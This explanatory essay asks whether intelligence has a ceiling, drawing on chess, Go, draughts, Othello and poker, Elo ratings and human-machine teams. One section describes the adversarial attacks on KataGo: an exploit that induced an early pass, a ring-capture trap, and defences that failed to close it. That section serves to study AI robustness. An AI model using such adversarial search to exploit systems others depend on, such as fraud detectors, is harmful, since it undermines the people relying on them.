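# Does intelligence have a ceiling? The argument from chess and Go

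## The argument from chess and Go, and what "ceiling" can mean

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It was the first machine to beat a reigning champion in a competitive match, and Francisco Toro recalled in the online magazine Persuasion that this shocked commentators who thought only humans could play top-level chess. Go, a board game from China with simpler rules and vastly more possible positions, took longer. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one. Programs for both games have improved a great deal since, and no human champion would now expect to win a match against the best of them.

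Some forecasters treat the two defeats as a preview. They infer that machines will overtake people at most cognitive tasks, meaning work that consists mainly of thinking, such as proving a theorem or planning a military campaign, and that the best human performance marks no natural limit. The argument has three premises:

1. In chess and Go, machines passed the best humans and have stayed ahead.
2. They could do so because human play was far below the best possible play, and because machine skill kept growing.
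3. Most cognitive tasks are like chess and Go in these respects.

Therefore machines will pass the best humans in most cognitive tasks and stay ahead.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, but it is easy to read too much into it. A program can surpass the best humans at chess by outscoring them over many games, without judging every position better than they do. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that Stockfish, the leading chess program, beats everyone even though a human understands the game better in some situations. AlphaGo also had a lapse. After the second game, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that the program's games look evenly matched to human players until it wins them. He later added a note that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had at least partly invalidated this description.

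Premise 2 joins two claims. The first concerns headroom, the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. In a match where the players take turns to move first, nobody can outscore an opponent who never makes a mistake, so if a machine outscores the champion, the champion had some headroom. The match result doesn't show how much better than the machine it is possible to play. The second claim is that machine skill kept rising. Otherwise, programs might have stalled at the level of a good amateur, even though much better play was possible.

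Most of the dispute is over premise 3. Chess and Go are a small, nonrandom sample. Both have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can easily play millions of practice games. Even among tasks that machines do well, the size of their lead varies enormously. The blog Second Thoughts suggests that computers beat people by less at chess than at multiplication because chess depends partly on complex strategic patterns, which human brains handle reasonably well. "Stay ahead" could therefore mean a millionfold lead in one task and a small one in another.

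The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made chess a prominent example, expected computers to far surpass humans at tasks from scientific discovery to military conquest, according to Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, think it "unlikely that artificial intelligence would plateau at or near human intelligence", at least where many AI systems work together. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who wrote the Understanding AI essay in late 2023, suspects instead that machines will level off at around human performance on many tasks. The computer scientist Narayanan objects that "most tasks aren't like chess" on a slide in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk about his work with Sayash Kapoor. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan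 and Kapoor, offers the history of chess as a parallel for how their argument may age.

### The stronger claim

People often confuse this argument with a stronger one, that intelligence as a whole has no practical ceiling. On the stronger view, a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks) could keep becoming more capable as long as someone kept adding computing power. The three premises do not establish this, because they only compare machines with the best humans. If machines overtook people at every task and then stalled five per cent above them, the argument's conclusion would be true even though the stronger claim was false.

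Chess and Go have scores, but to extend the argument from single tasks to "intelligence as a whole" and claim that it has no ceiling, one also needs a scale on which intelligence could rise. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) argues that no one has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as far as it can be measured, is what the tests test.

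Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal scale of this kind in 2007. It scores an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks (roughly, those a computer program could set and mark), with more weight on simpler ones. Genewein and colleagues explain that a theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score, but no computer can run AIXI, so real machines can only approach that score. The best-developed theory that treats intelligence as a quantity therefore also gives it a ceiling in principle, though the ceiling may be very far above any human.

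Nor do the premises settle how fast machines would climb. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, considers a process in which each machine designs its successor, and asks whether design might be like chess, with ever larger increases in a machine's intelligence bringing merely linear gains in its performance as a designer. Write I for intelligence and suppose that its growth rate is proportional to its logarithm:

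dI/dt ∝ log I

On this model, intelligence grows with time T roughly like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. There is no "intelligence explosion", in which smarter machines build still smarter ones at an accelerating pace. But intelligence has no maximum either, and the machines could pass every human champion. Someone could accept the whole argument from chess and Go and still expect progress above the human level to be slow and expensive.

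### Four things "ceiling" can mean

Two people who disagree about whether a task has a ceiling may be talking about different things. The word has at least four senses:

- **The best possible score**: a result that no player, however able, could improve on. In a game this is the result of perfect play, which never turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss.
- **The best affordable score**: the highest level that anyone can reach with the time, computing power, data and money available. It moves as those things get cheaper.
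- **A limit at or near human level**: a barrier that machines cannot get much past and that lies close to where the best humans already are.
- **A point past which more skill brings little benefit**: the score may keep rising, but whatever people wanted the score for, such as profits or cures, hardly changes.

In tic-tac-toe the first three of these are the same. An ordinary adult who has thought about the game for an afternoon never loses, and two such adults always draw. There are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, so a laptop can check them all in moments, but it still only draws against the adult. The best possible score is within reach of the computing power we have, and human players already achieve it. Premise 2 fails here because there is no room above human level, however much computing power the machine has.

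Even in this tiny game, the benefit of more skill depends on the opponent. More skill doesn't help against an opponent who never errs, but it still helps an adult playing a small child. If the adult opens in the centre, four of the child's eight possible replies (the corners) are safe. If the adult opens in a corner, only the centre is safe, and the other seven replies lose to correct play. Both openings count as perfect play, but an adult who knows to open in the corner will win more often.

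Whether chess has a ceiling depends on which sense of the word is meant. Chess has a best possible result, because the rules force every game to end, but nobody knows what that result is, and checking every line of play is far beyond any computer. There is also a limit to how well engines can play with a given amount of computing power, but that limit has been rising for decades. Human level was not a ceiling, since engines have passed it. For many purposes, though, the benefit of stronger play does have a ceiling. A club player who wants to find out where she went wrong in a game would notice little difference between this year's best engine and one from several years ago.

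The same distinctions show that some of the disputants disagree less than they seem to. Lee's Understanding AI essay concerns a limit at human level, which he expects AI systems to reach when they run out of human knowledge to learn. He compares them to a physics student who may reach the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks. Reading 180 more will not give her a superhuman grasp of it, because they contain little that she has not already learned. But he also writes that it is "entirely possible" that AI systems will eventually surpass humans at almost all cognitive tasks. His plateau therefore looks more like a period when progress depends on slow and costly trial and error than a barrier, which makes it a claim about the best score achievable with the available resources.

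Narayanan sorts the limits on human ability into computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (writing) and limits of knowledge (medical research). A bigger computer directly removes only the computational kind. An intrinsic limit on writing would presumably mean that the best authors have little room to improve, like the best tic-tac-toe players. Medical research may have any amount of room to improve, but somebody has to run the trials and wait for the patients to respond, so the obstacle is again cost and time.

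Genewein and colleagues base their argument on what computers can do and brains cannot, rather than on board games. An AI can run faster on better hardware, copy itself together with everything it has learned, and pool the experience of many copies. They conclude that AI is unlikely to stop improving near human level, and that diminishing returns or hard limits in scaling up computing may determine where it does stop.

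Sceptics of the bolder claim can accept much of this. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, accepts that AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting. He argues that people apply intelligence first where feedback is fastest and clearest, so the remaining problems are those where it is worth less, and he concludes that its power is "unlikely to keep climbing". His argument concerns the ceiling on benefit, which the argument from chess and Go does not address, because the point of playing chess well is to win, whereas a better theory of cancer is valuable mainly for what it leads to.

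### How Elo ratings measure a lead

Much of the evidence about how far machines are ahead comes in Elo ratings, a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. A rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player)/400))

Here E is the player's expected score per game, where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Players with equal ratings should each score 0.5. Every 400 rating points of lead multiplies the ratio of the player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so a player 400 points ahead should score about 0.91. A player's rating rises after a better result than the formula predicted and falls after a worse one, so over many games the ratings tend towards values that predict results well.

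In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford puts a beginner's rating at around 1000 and a strong club player's at 1800. Kasparov was rated 2795 when he lost to Deep Blue, and the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Suppose an engine rated 3558 plays Carlsen at his peak. The engine's lead is 676 points, so the exponent is −676/400 = −1.69. 10 to that power is about 0.02, so E = 1/1.02, or about 98%. Over a hundred games the engine should score about 98 points, but the formula doesn't distinguish between, for example, 98 wins with two losses and 96 wins with four draws.

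The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so the scale has no built-in top. Adding a thousand points to every player's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. A list of ratings can therefore show who is ahead of whom, but not how far the leader is from perfect play. Where everyone already plays perfectly, ratings bunch together. For example, a tic-tac-toe program and a competent adult would draw every game and end up with equal ratings.

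The 98% should also be read with caution, because human ratings come from tournaments between humans and engine ratings come from games between engines, with few games connecting the two pools. If the people who run an engine list added 200 points to every engine, predictions for games between engines would not change, but the lead over Carlsen would grow from 676 points to 876 and his predicted share of the score would fall from 2% to 0.6%. Understanding AI gave Stockfish a rating of 3545, while *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives 3700, which would put the odds against Carlsen at his peak at more than 100 to 1. Games between humans and engines are better evidence than comparing ratings from two lists. The same essay notes that in November 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top grandmasters, while playing two pawns down.

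## How long machines took to pass the best players, and whether they stay ahead

It is less certain when machines passed the best human players than the famous matches suggest. For several games, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, estimated how long machines took to improve from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human.

| Game | Beginner level | Best human level | Years between |
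|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |

The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). They start in 1957 with the Bernstein program, the first complete chess program, which had an Elo rating of around 800. That rating comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it, and another unsourced chart puts some machine above 1000 in about 1950. The evidence for the end date is better. In 2006 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which keeps a rating list for programs, rated Rybka 1.2 at 2902, when the highest rating any human had reached was Kasparov's 2851. The human and engine lists may be misaligned by a hundred points or so. On these figures, though, the best programs gained about 43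 points a year between 1957 and 2006, so an error of that size would move the end date by only two or three years. They then gained about 47 points a year up to 2020, when the top program was rated 3558, so the pace barely changed after they passed the best human.

Machines can be said to have passed the best humans at chess in either 1997 or 2006. Most people would choose 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. But it won by only 3½ points to 2½, which is weak evidence that it was stronger, because two equal players who draw half their games will still produce a winner in 77% of six-game matches. Deep Blue was also a purpose-built supercomputer, and programs on ordinary computers at the time played at around 2400 to 2500, some 300 points or more below Kasparov. By 2006, a program for ordinary computers had a higher rating than any human had ever held. Its lead was only 51 points, which predicts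 a score of 57%, about what Deep Blue had scored against Kasparov.

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, but early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs reached beginner level before 1987, relying on informed guesses, including some by the developer of a successful Go program. She dates their passing the best players to 2017, a year after Lee Sedol's defeat. In May of that year AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match. In October DeepMind announced a new version that had won 89 of 100 games against the May version, or odds of about 8 to 1. In the Elo system odds multiply along a chain of opponents, so the new version would have been the favourite against Ke Jie even if the May version could beat him only one time in eight. This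 reasoning assumes that a single number captures a player's strength, which later experiments with Go programs undermined.

The draughts figure is the least reliable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies mostly on Wikipedia and notes discrepancies in it. It counts from a 1956 television demonstration of Arthur Samuel's program, and nobody seems to know how well that program played. By 1994 a machine had roughly drawn level with the best human. That year the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title when Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer.

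### How wide is the human range?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thinks the range of human intelligence is narrow. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, sets out Yudkowsky's reasoning. By objective measures, such as the number of neurons or the amount of evolution involved, the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. People tend to picture all four at roughly equal intervals on a scale of intelligence. An AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might therefore go from average person to Einstein in a day. But if machines needed decades to get from beginner to champion, the human range may be very wide.

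Alexander once thought that Go supported this. In 1997 the program Handtalk won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start, and in September 2015 no program was yet known to have beaten a professional on even terms. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. But Go programs had improved gradually for decades before AlphaGo's jump, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts found the same gradual improvement in many fields. Alexander found her data very convincing and looked for a way to reconcile it with Yudkowsky's argument.

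Grace's own explanation is that each generation acquires new harmful mutations. If these impair thinking, people will differ considerably in ability even though their brains share almost the same design. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but an engineer learns very little from that about how hard it would be to build a better one. Alexander accepts this as a reason why people differ, but he still wonders why the gap between an average person and Einstein isn't tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person.

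Perhaps human brains are bad at chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building things from blocks. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of blocks, and it performs a couple of operations a second. An untrained chess player might similarly be able to use only a sliver of the brain's power for the game, while a master has learned to use much more. Beginners would then play almost as badly as possible, which fits AI Impacts' finding that the first complete chess program was already about as good as a human beginner. Driving fits this idea less well, because it uses the vision and coordination that brains evolved to provide, yet the self-driving cars of 2017, when Alexander was writing, had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

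He also considers whether "human level" is often an average of very uneven abilities. A program that is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others will fall somewhere in between overall. Chess programs were like this for years after Deep Blue, and strong players knew how to steer them into positions they handled badly. But it seems odd that the average falls within the human range so often. A reader's reply to Alexander partly explains this by pointing out that people only stage contests between humans and computers when both have a chance. There is no record of a long contest at addition, for example, because computers never spent decades catching up with accountants.

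Alternatively, the human range may really be enormous. On an imaginary scale where a mouse scores 10 and a chimpanzee 20, the least able person might score 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200, so most of the distance from mouse to Einstein would lie within the human range. Alexander offers brain size as weak support. In a sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. If the human range is that wide, AI that improves steadily will take a long time to get from average to Einstein. But evolution would then have increased intelligence hugely in very little time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

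Games can't settle which of these explanations is right. Mice don't play chess, so chess ratings can't show how the width of the human range compares with the gap between mice and humans. The record does show that machines don't always pass quickly through the human range once they enter it.

The implications for general AI are less clear. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, noted that backgammon programs took about two decades to cross the human range, and argued that if narrow skills cross it slowly and at different times, a combination of many such skills won't cross it much faster. She added that general AI might be different, because faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, whereas better algorithms or more data might drive general AI. A system that thinks more as people do might also gain more from each doubling of its hardware than a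 chess program does.

Crossing times outside board games vary a great deal. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* lists 18 years for *limit* hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, from a better-than-average program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. For ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, it lists only four years, from 2013, when programs made about twice as many errors as people, to 2017. A deep neural network first won that contest in 2012, and several large companies then entered. Crossing times seem to depend at least as much on when good methods and substantial funding arrived as on how wide the human range is, so the 49 years for chess are a poor guide to a task that well-funded laboratories are working on now. The argument from chess and Go doesn't depend on how quickly machines crossed the human range.

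### When human partners stopped helping

A machine can beat every human and still play better with a human's help, as seems to have been true in chess for some years after 1997. In "freestyle" tournaments, players could use any software they liked, and people called a human-machine team a centaur. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of these tournaments online between 2005 and 2008. Kasparov, quoted in *AI in Chess* (2026), concluded from the 2005 results that a weak human with a machine and a good working method did better than either a strong computer alone or a strong human with a machine and a worse method.

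The economist Tyler Cowen writes in *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that the human partner's job was to choose between programs when they recommended different moves, so the partner usually wasn't there to supply chess judgment.

It is uncertain how much this helped, even in its best years. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a study by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, compares 850 performances by freestyle players with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. It used Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013, to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'. Teams that consulted several programs and played the consensus move might well match another good program often without making smaller errors. Stockfish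 also spent less time on each move than the players had, so it could have marked some of their best ideas as errors.

No single event ended the centaurs' advantage, but *AI in Chess* dates the end of their era to about 2014. Cowen wrote in 2024 that engines had for years been too strong for pairing them with a human to make sense. Engines had since become somewhat more varied again, because they now work on quite different principles, and it was once more unclear which to trust, but a program now makes that choice.

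The best case for a continuing human contribution comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and the international federation permits engines. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says that comparing the best human with an engine stopped being relevant after 2005, but it describes opening research as joint work between human and engine. Jon Edwards, who won the world correspondence title in 2022, credits long-range planning. In an interview quoted in the online discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, he describes taking 38 moves to force an opponent to advance a pawn one square, a plan he says no computer would have considered.

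That game ended in a draw. Edwards won only two games in the final, one because his opponent entered the wrong move and the other because his opponent withdrew. The chess blog 200 Open Games (2023) counts only one game in the whole event that was won through play. According to the blog, humans still have plenty of room to choose the kind of position they want, but the contest is "ultimately futile" because Stockfish will defend any position that is at all sound. The many draws don't prove that the humans contributed nothing, because a small advantage may never become a win against an opponent who also has an engine. A participant in the online discussion suggested a fairer test, in which Edwards would use his equipment against an unmodified engine operated by a novice.

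A useful human partner becomes useless as the engine improves because the human is right in fewer of their disagreements. Suppose they disagree about ten moves in a game, and each disagreement matters equally. The team gains by letting the human overrule the engine if the human is right about six of them. Once the human is right about only one, the team does best by playing the engine's moves, unless the human can tell which one it is.

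Research on other tasks fits this reasoning. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to hurt performance in tasks that required a decision and help in tasks that involved creating something. MIT Sloan, the business school where the research took place, reports that combinations worked best where the humans were already better than the AI. Where the AI was better, giving a human the final say made results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where AI alone was right 73% of the time.

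These experiments predate most current AI systems, so their averages are out of date. The dependence on relative skill should hold up better, and it suggests that as AI improves, humans will stop adding to the machine's performance in more and more tasks, as happened in chess. But a human who is weaker overall can still help if they make different mistakes from the machine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Mixed groups did better than doctors alone or AI systems alone because their errors partly cancelled out. Chess teams presumably had this advantage too, until engines made so few mistakes that human players could seldom spot one.

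### Human players after AlphaGo

Humans could in principle have caught up again by learning from the machines, and Go professionals did learn from them. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. According to Scientific American's summary, the quality of the professionals' decisions stayed roughly level for 66 years, then began to climb after AlphaGo's matches of 2016 and 2017. Players also started to try unfamiliar moves earlier in the game. New moves had on average been worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but Shin and colleagues found that novelty was associated with better decisions afterwards. The timing is strong evidence that the programs caused the improvement, though a study of historical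 games can't show how much came from new ideas and how much from better practice partners.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, extended the record to 2026 and looked at style instead. They measured what they call strategic tension, or how much the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. To calculate it, they had the Go program KataGo estimate who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and contested areas shifted together. They repeated this many times to build a network of dependencies, and used the largest eigenvalue of its matrix as the measure. A high value means a single move can upset several areas at once.

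Tension in professional Go games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008 as programs improved, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. A general gain in skill alone does not explain this, because stronger amateurs have less tension in their games than weaker ones. Professionals seem to have adopted the engines' way of leaving many fights unresolved, but they have more trouble with the resulting positions than the engines do. In balanced positions, human error rates rise steadily through the late middle game, while the engines' rates appear to stay low.

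Professional Go players have improved over ten years of studying with programs, but the best programs are still stronger. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, but with two extra stones on the board at the start, worth roughly 18 or 19 points. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he needed the handicap because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. He also had far more time. In the final game he had five hours and KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to 0dev's *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match*. In casual games at a minute a move, two stones have not been enough for most professionals. Lantz, in *Go Lives*, reports that FineArt, a Chinese program, gives them that handicap and still wins about 90% of the time.

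### The amateur who beat KataGo

The main exception to the machines' dominance began with a program that plays Go badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained this program, the adversary, specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned by self-play, in games against copies of itself. The adversary instead played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. It couldn't see inside KataGo, but it could submit any position to KataGo's neural network and use the output to predict KataGo's next move. It started by playing random moves against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to later versions as it began to win.

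The team's first adversary won on a technicality by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that computers use. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It never worked after the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result.

They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found a much more serious flaw. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, until perhaps one move before it loses the ring and the game. Human players easily see the capture coming.

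KataGo loses to the adversary less often when it calculates more, but it still loses most games. The usual measure of calculation is the number of visits, roughly how many positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where the researchers estimate KataGo is already much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97% of games. At ten million visits, which would take a high-end home computer over an hour per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

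Yet the same adversary that beats KataGo loses to ordinary amateurs, who would have no hope against a professional, while KataGo beats every professional. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. Ratings work well when players meet a normal range of opponents, so Grace's estimate for AlphaGo and Ke Jie is probably safe. But ratings describe average strength, and worst-case strength, meaning how well a player does against the opponent best suited to beat it, needs a separate test.

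People could use the discovery too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine ranks one level below the top amateur grade, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board*, which cites the Financial Times, and more than 90% against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won one game after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

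KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), training a new adversary against each.

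| Defence | Adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The researchers ran the nine rounds to try to exhaust the possible attacks. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to defeat nearly everything it had met, but a new variation could still beat it, and training the last adversary took only about a quarter of the computing power used to train the version of KataGo it beat. The variations differ in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, but humans find them all much the same and equally easy to deal with. Wu made a similar point in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the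 research organisation FAR.AI, saying he would not put much weight on which variant a particular adversary finds.

The third defence tested one explanation of the flaw. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might fail to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it lost to the same attack. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never see the positions that would expose a blind spot shared by both sides. Their experiments also revealed a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The adversary that exploited this weakness won 91% of games against KataGo at 512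 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more.

Later work has reduced the weakness but not removed it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. Across 24 openings, the ring attack worked on it less often than on a purely convolutional network. Its designers trained it only on human games and expect self-play to make it more resistant, but Tseng and colleagues' suspicion would suggest the opposite. These results don't show which of them is right.

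The problem also occurs outside Go. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) reports on programs for a card game used in AI competitions. Two programs that were closely matched against each other finished 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. Each program faced only one such opponent, so the exact gap means little, but the head-to-head result again failed to predict robustness.

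The attacks also have limits. They rely on unrestricted practice against a program that doesn't learn between games, whereas a human champion who lost to the ring trick once would be unlikely to lose to it fourteen times. Discovering them takes a lot of computing power, about 14% as much as KataGo's own training in the case of the ring adversary. Pelrine won with a method that a machine had found. As far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the flaw before the adversary found it, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

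The lead in average strength looks permanent. Programs keep every improvement, and today's Go professionals, the best prepared in history, still need a handicap against them. But an opponent who has studied a particular program can sometimes beat it with play that would fail against a competent amateur, and greater average strength did not protect KataGo from this. Outside games, such weaknesses matter more in war or fraud detection, where an opponent has the motive and opportunity to search for them, than in treating a disease or proving a theorem, where there is no opponent.

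## How far the best humans are from perfect play

Premise 2 requires the best humans to fall short of perfect play. Measuring the gap requires knowing what perfect play would achieve, which researchers have worked out for some games. In 1913 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved that a best result exists for every two-player game that must end, has no luck or hidden information, and makes one player's gain the other's loss. Chess, Go and draughts all meet these conditions.

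The usual proof works backwards from the end of the game. Every finished position is a win, a draw or a loss. One move earlier, a position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Otherwise it is a draw. Because every game ends, repeating this step eventually classifies the starting position too. In chess, therefore, either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw, but nobody knows which of these is true.

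Researchers call a game *weakly solved* once they know the result of perfect play and have a practical method for achieving it from the starting position. Hex on large boards is not weakly solved, because mathematicians know that the first player can win but not how.

### Draughts and Othello

Draughts has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. *Checkers is solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reported, after a project that began in 1989, that perfect play leads to a draw. The project's programs worked from both ends of the game. One set computed the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all, starting with a single piece and adding one at a time. Another set searched forward from the opening until each line of play reached one of these positions.

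The forward search covered only about 10^14 positions, or one in five million. Proving that Black can hold a draw requires only one adequate reply to each of White's moves, and the same goes for White. Most positions arise only after moves that the proof can ignore.

The result was the draw that grandmasters had expected for decades. When the researchers compared the proof's main lines with published human analysis, they found only unimportant errors, all in the human analysis. Marion Tinsley, the champion who faced Chinook in 1994, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He may have made other losing mistakes that his opponents failed to exploit, but he can't have been far from perfect in the positions that came up in serious play.

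Humans did worse in less familiar positions. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes a position that draughts masters had believed for 97 years was a win for White, until Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a ten-piece position in which forcing the win takes 279 moves, counting both players' moves.

Othello, in which players flip each other's discs, is much bigger, with about 10^28 positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) showed that the game is a draw with perfect play. Takizawa listed nearly three million positions that can arise after ten moves and picked out 2,587 that would prove the draw if a strong Othello program had predicted their results correctly. A supercomputer confirmed every prediction by solving about 1.5 billion later positions.

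Human experts had also predicted this draw, but they were much further from playing perfectly. In 1997 the program Logistello, itself imperfect, beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, six games to nil. Murakami must therefore have made a losing mistake in every game that started from a drawn position.

As in tic-tac-toe, a perfect player of these games may still improve against weaker opponents. Takizawa's program never loses, but it may fail to win after an opponent blunders. Grace notes that draughts programs could presumably get better at beating weaker players.

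### Poker

In poker the players can't see each other's cards, so Zermelo's theorem doesn't apply. There is still a best result, measured as an average amount of money per hand. A perfect player has to vary some choices at random so that an opponent who knows the strategy can't profit from it. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a program, Cepheus, that comes extremely close to perfect play in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Cepheus learned by playing against itself, and after each round it moved towards the choices that would have earned more. Its 1,579 rounds took 900 years of processor time.

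Bowling and colleagues calculate that even the opponent best suited to beat Cepheus would win only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the game's basic stake) per hand on average. Someone who used that opponent's strategy without error for 12 hours a day for 70 years would still have about a one-in-20 chance of finishing behind. The researchers therefore call the game "essentially" weakly solved.

The public could then play Cepheus online. Among the 821 accounts that played at least 500 hands, the strongest fifth lost 87 units per hand and the weakest fifth lost 225. Professionals aim to win about 50 units per hand from a weaker player, so even the strongest group was well short of perfect play.

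The best professionals were probably closer. In 2008 an earlier program, Polaris, narrowly beat a team of them, and that version of Polaris loses only 22 units per hand to Cepheus. If the professionals were about as good as Polaris, their distance from perfect play was roughly 22 units too. But Polaris does far worse against the opponent best suited to beat it:

| Program | Loss per hand to Cepheus | Loss per hand to its worst-case opponent |
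|---|---|---|
| Polaris (2008) | 22 | 235 |
| Hyperborean (2009) | 19 | 441 |
| Hyperborean (2011) | 8 | 106 |
| Cepheus (2014) | 0 | 1 |

The 2009 version of Hyperborean lost less to Cepheus than Polaris did, although its worst-case loss was nearly twice Polaris's. So a player can have nearly perfect average results and still be easy to exploit, as KataGo was in Go. Nobody has calculated the worst-case loss of a human professional, and it may be much larger than the 22 units.

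### Estimates for chess

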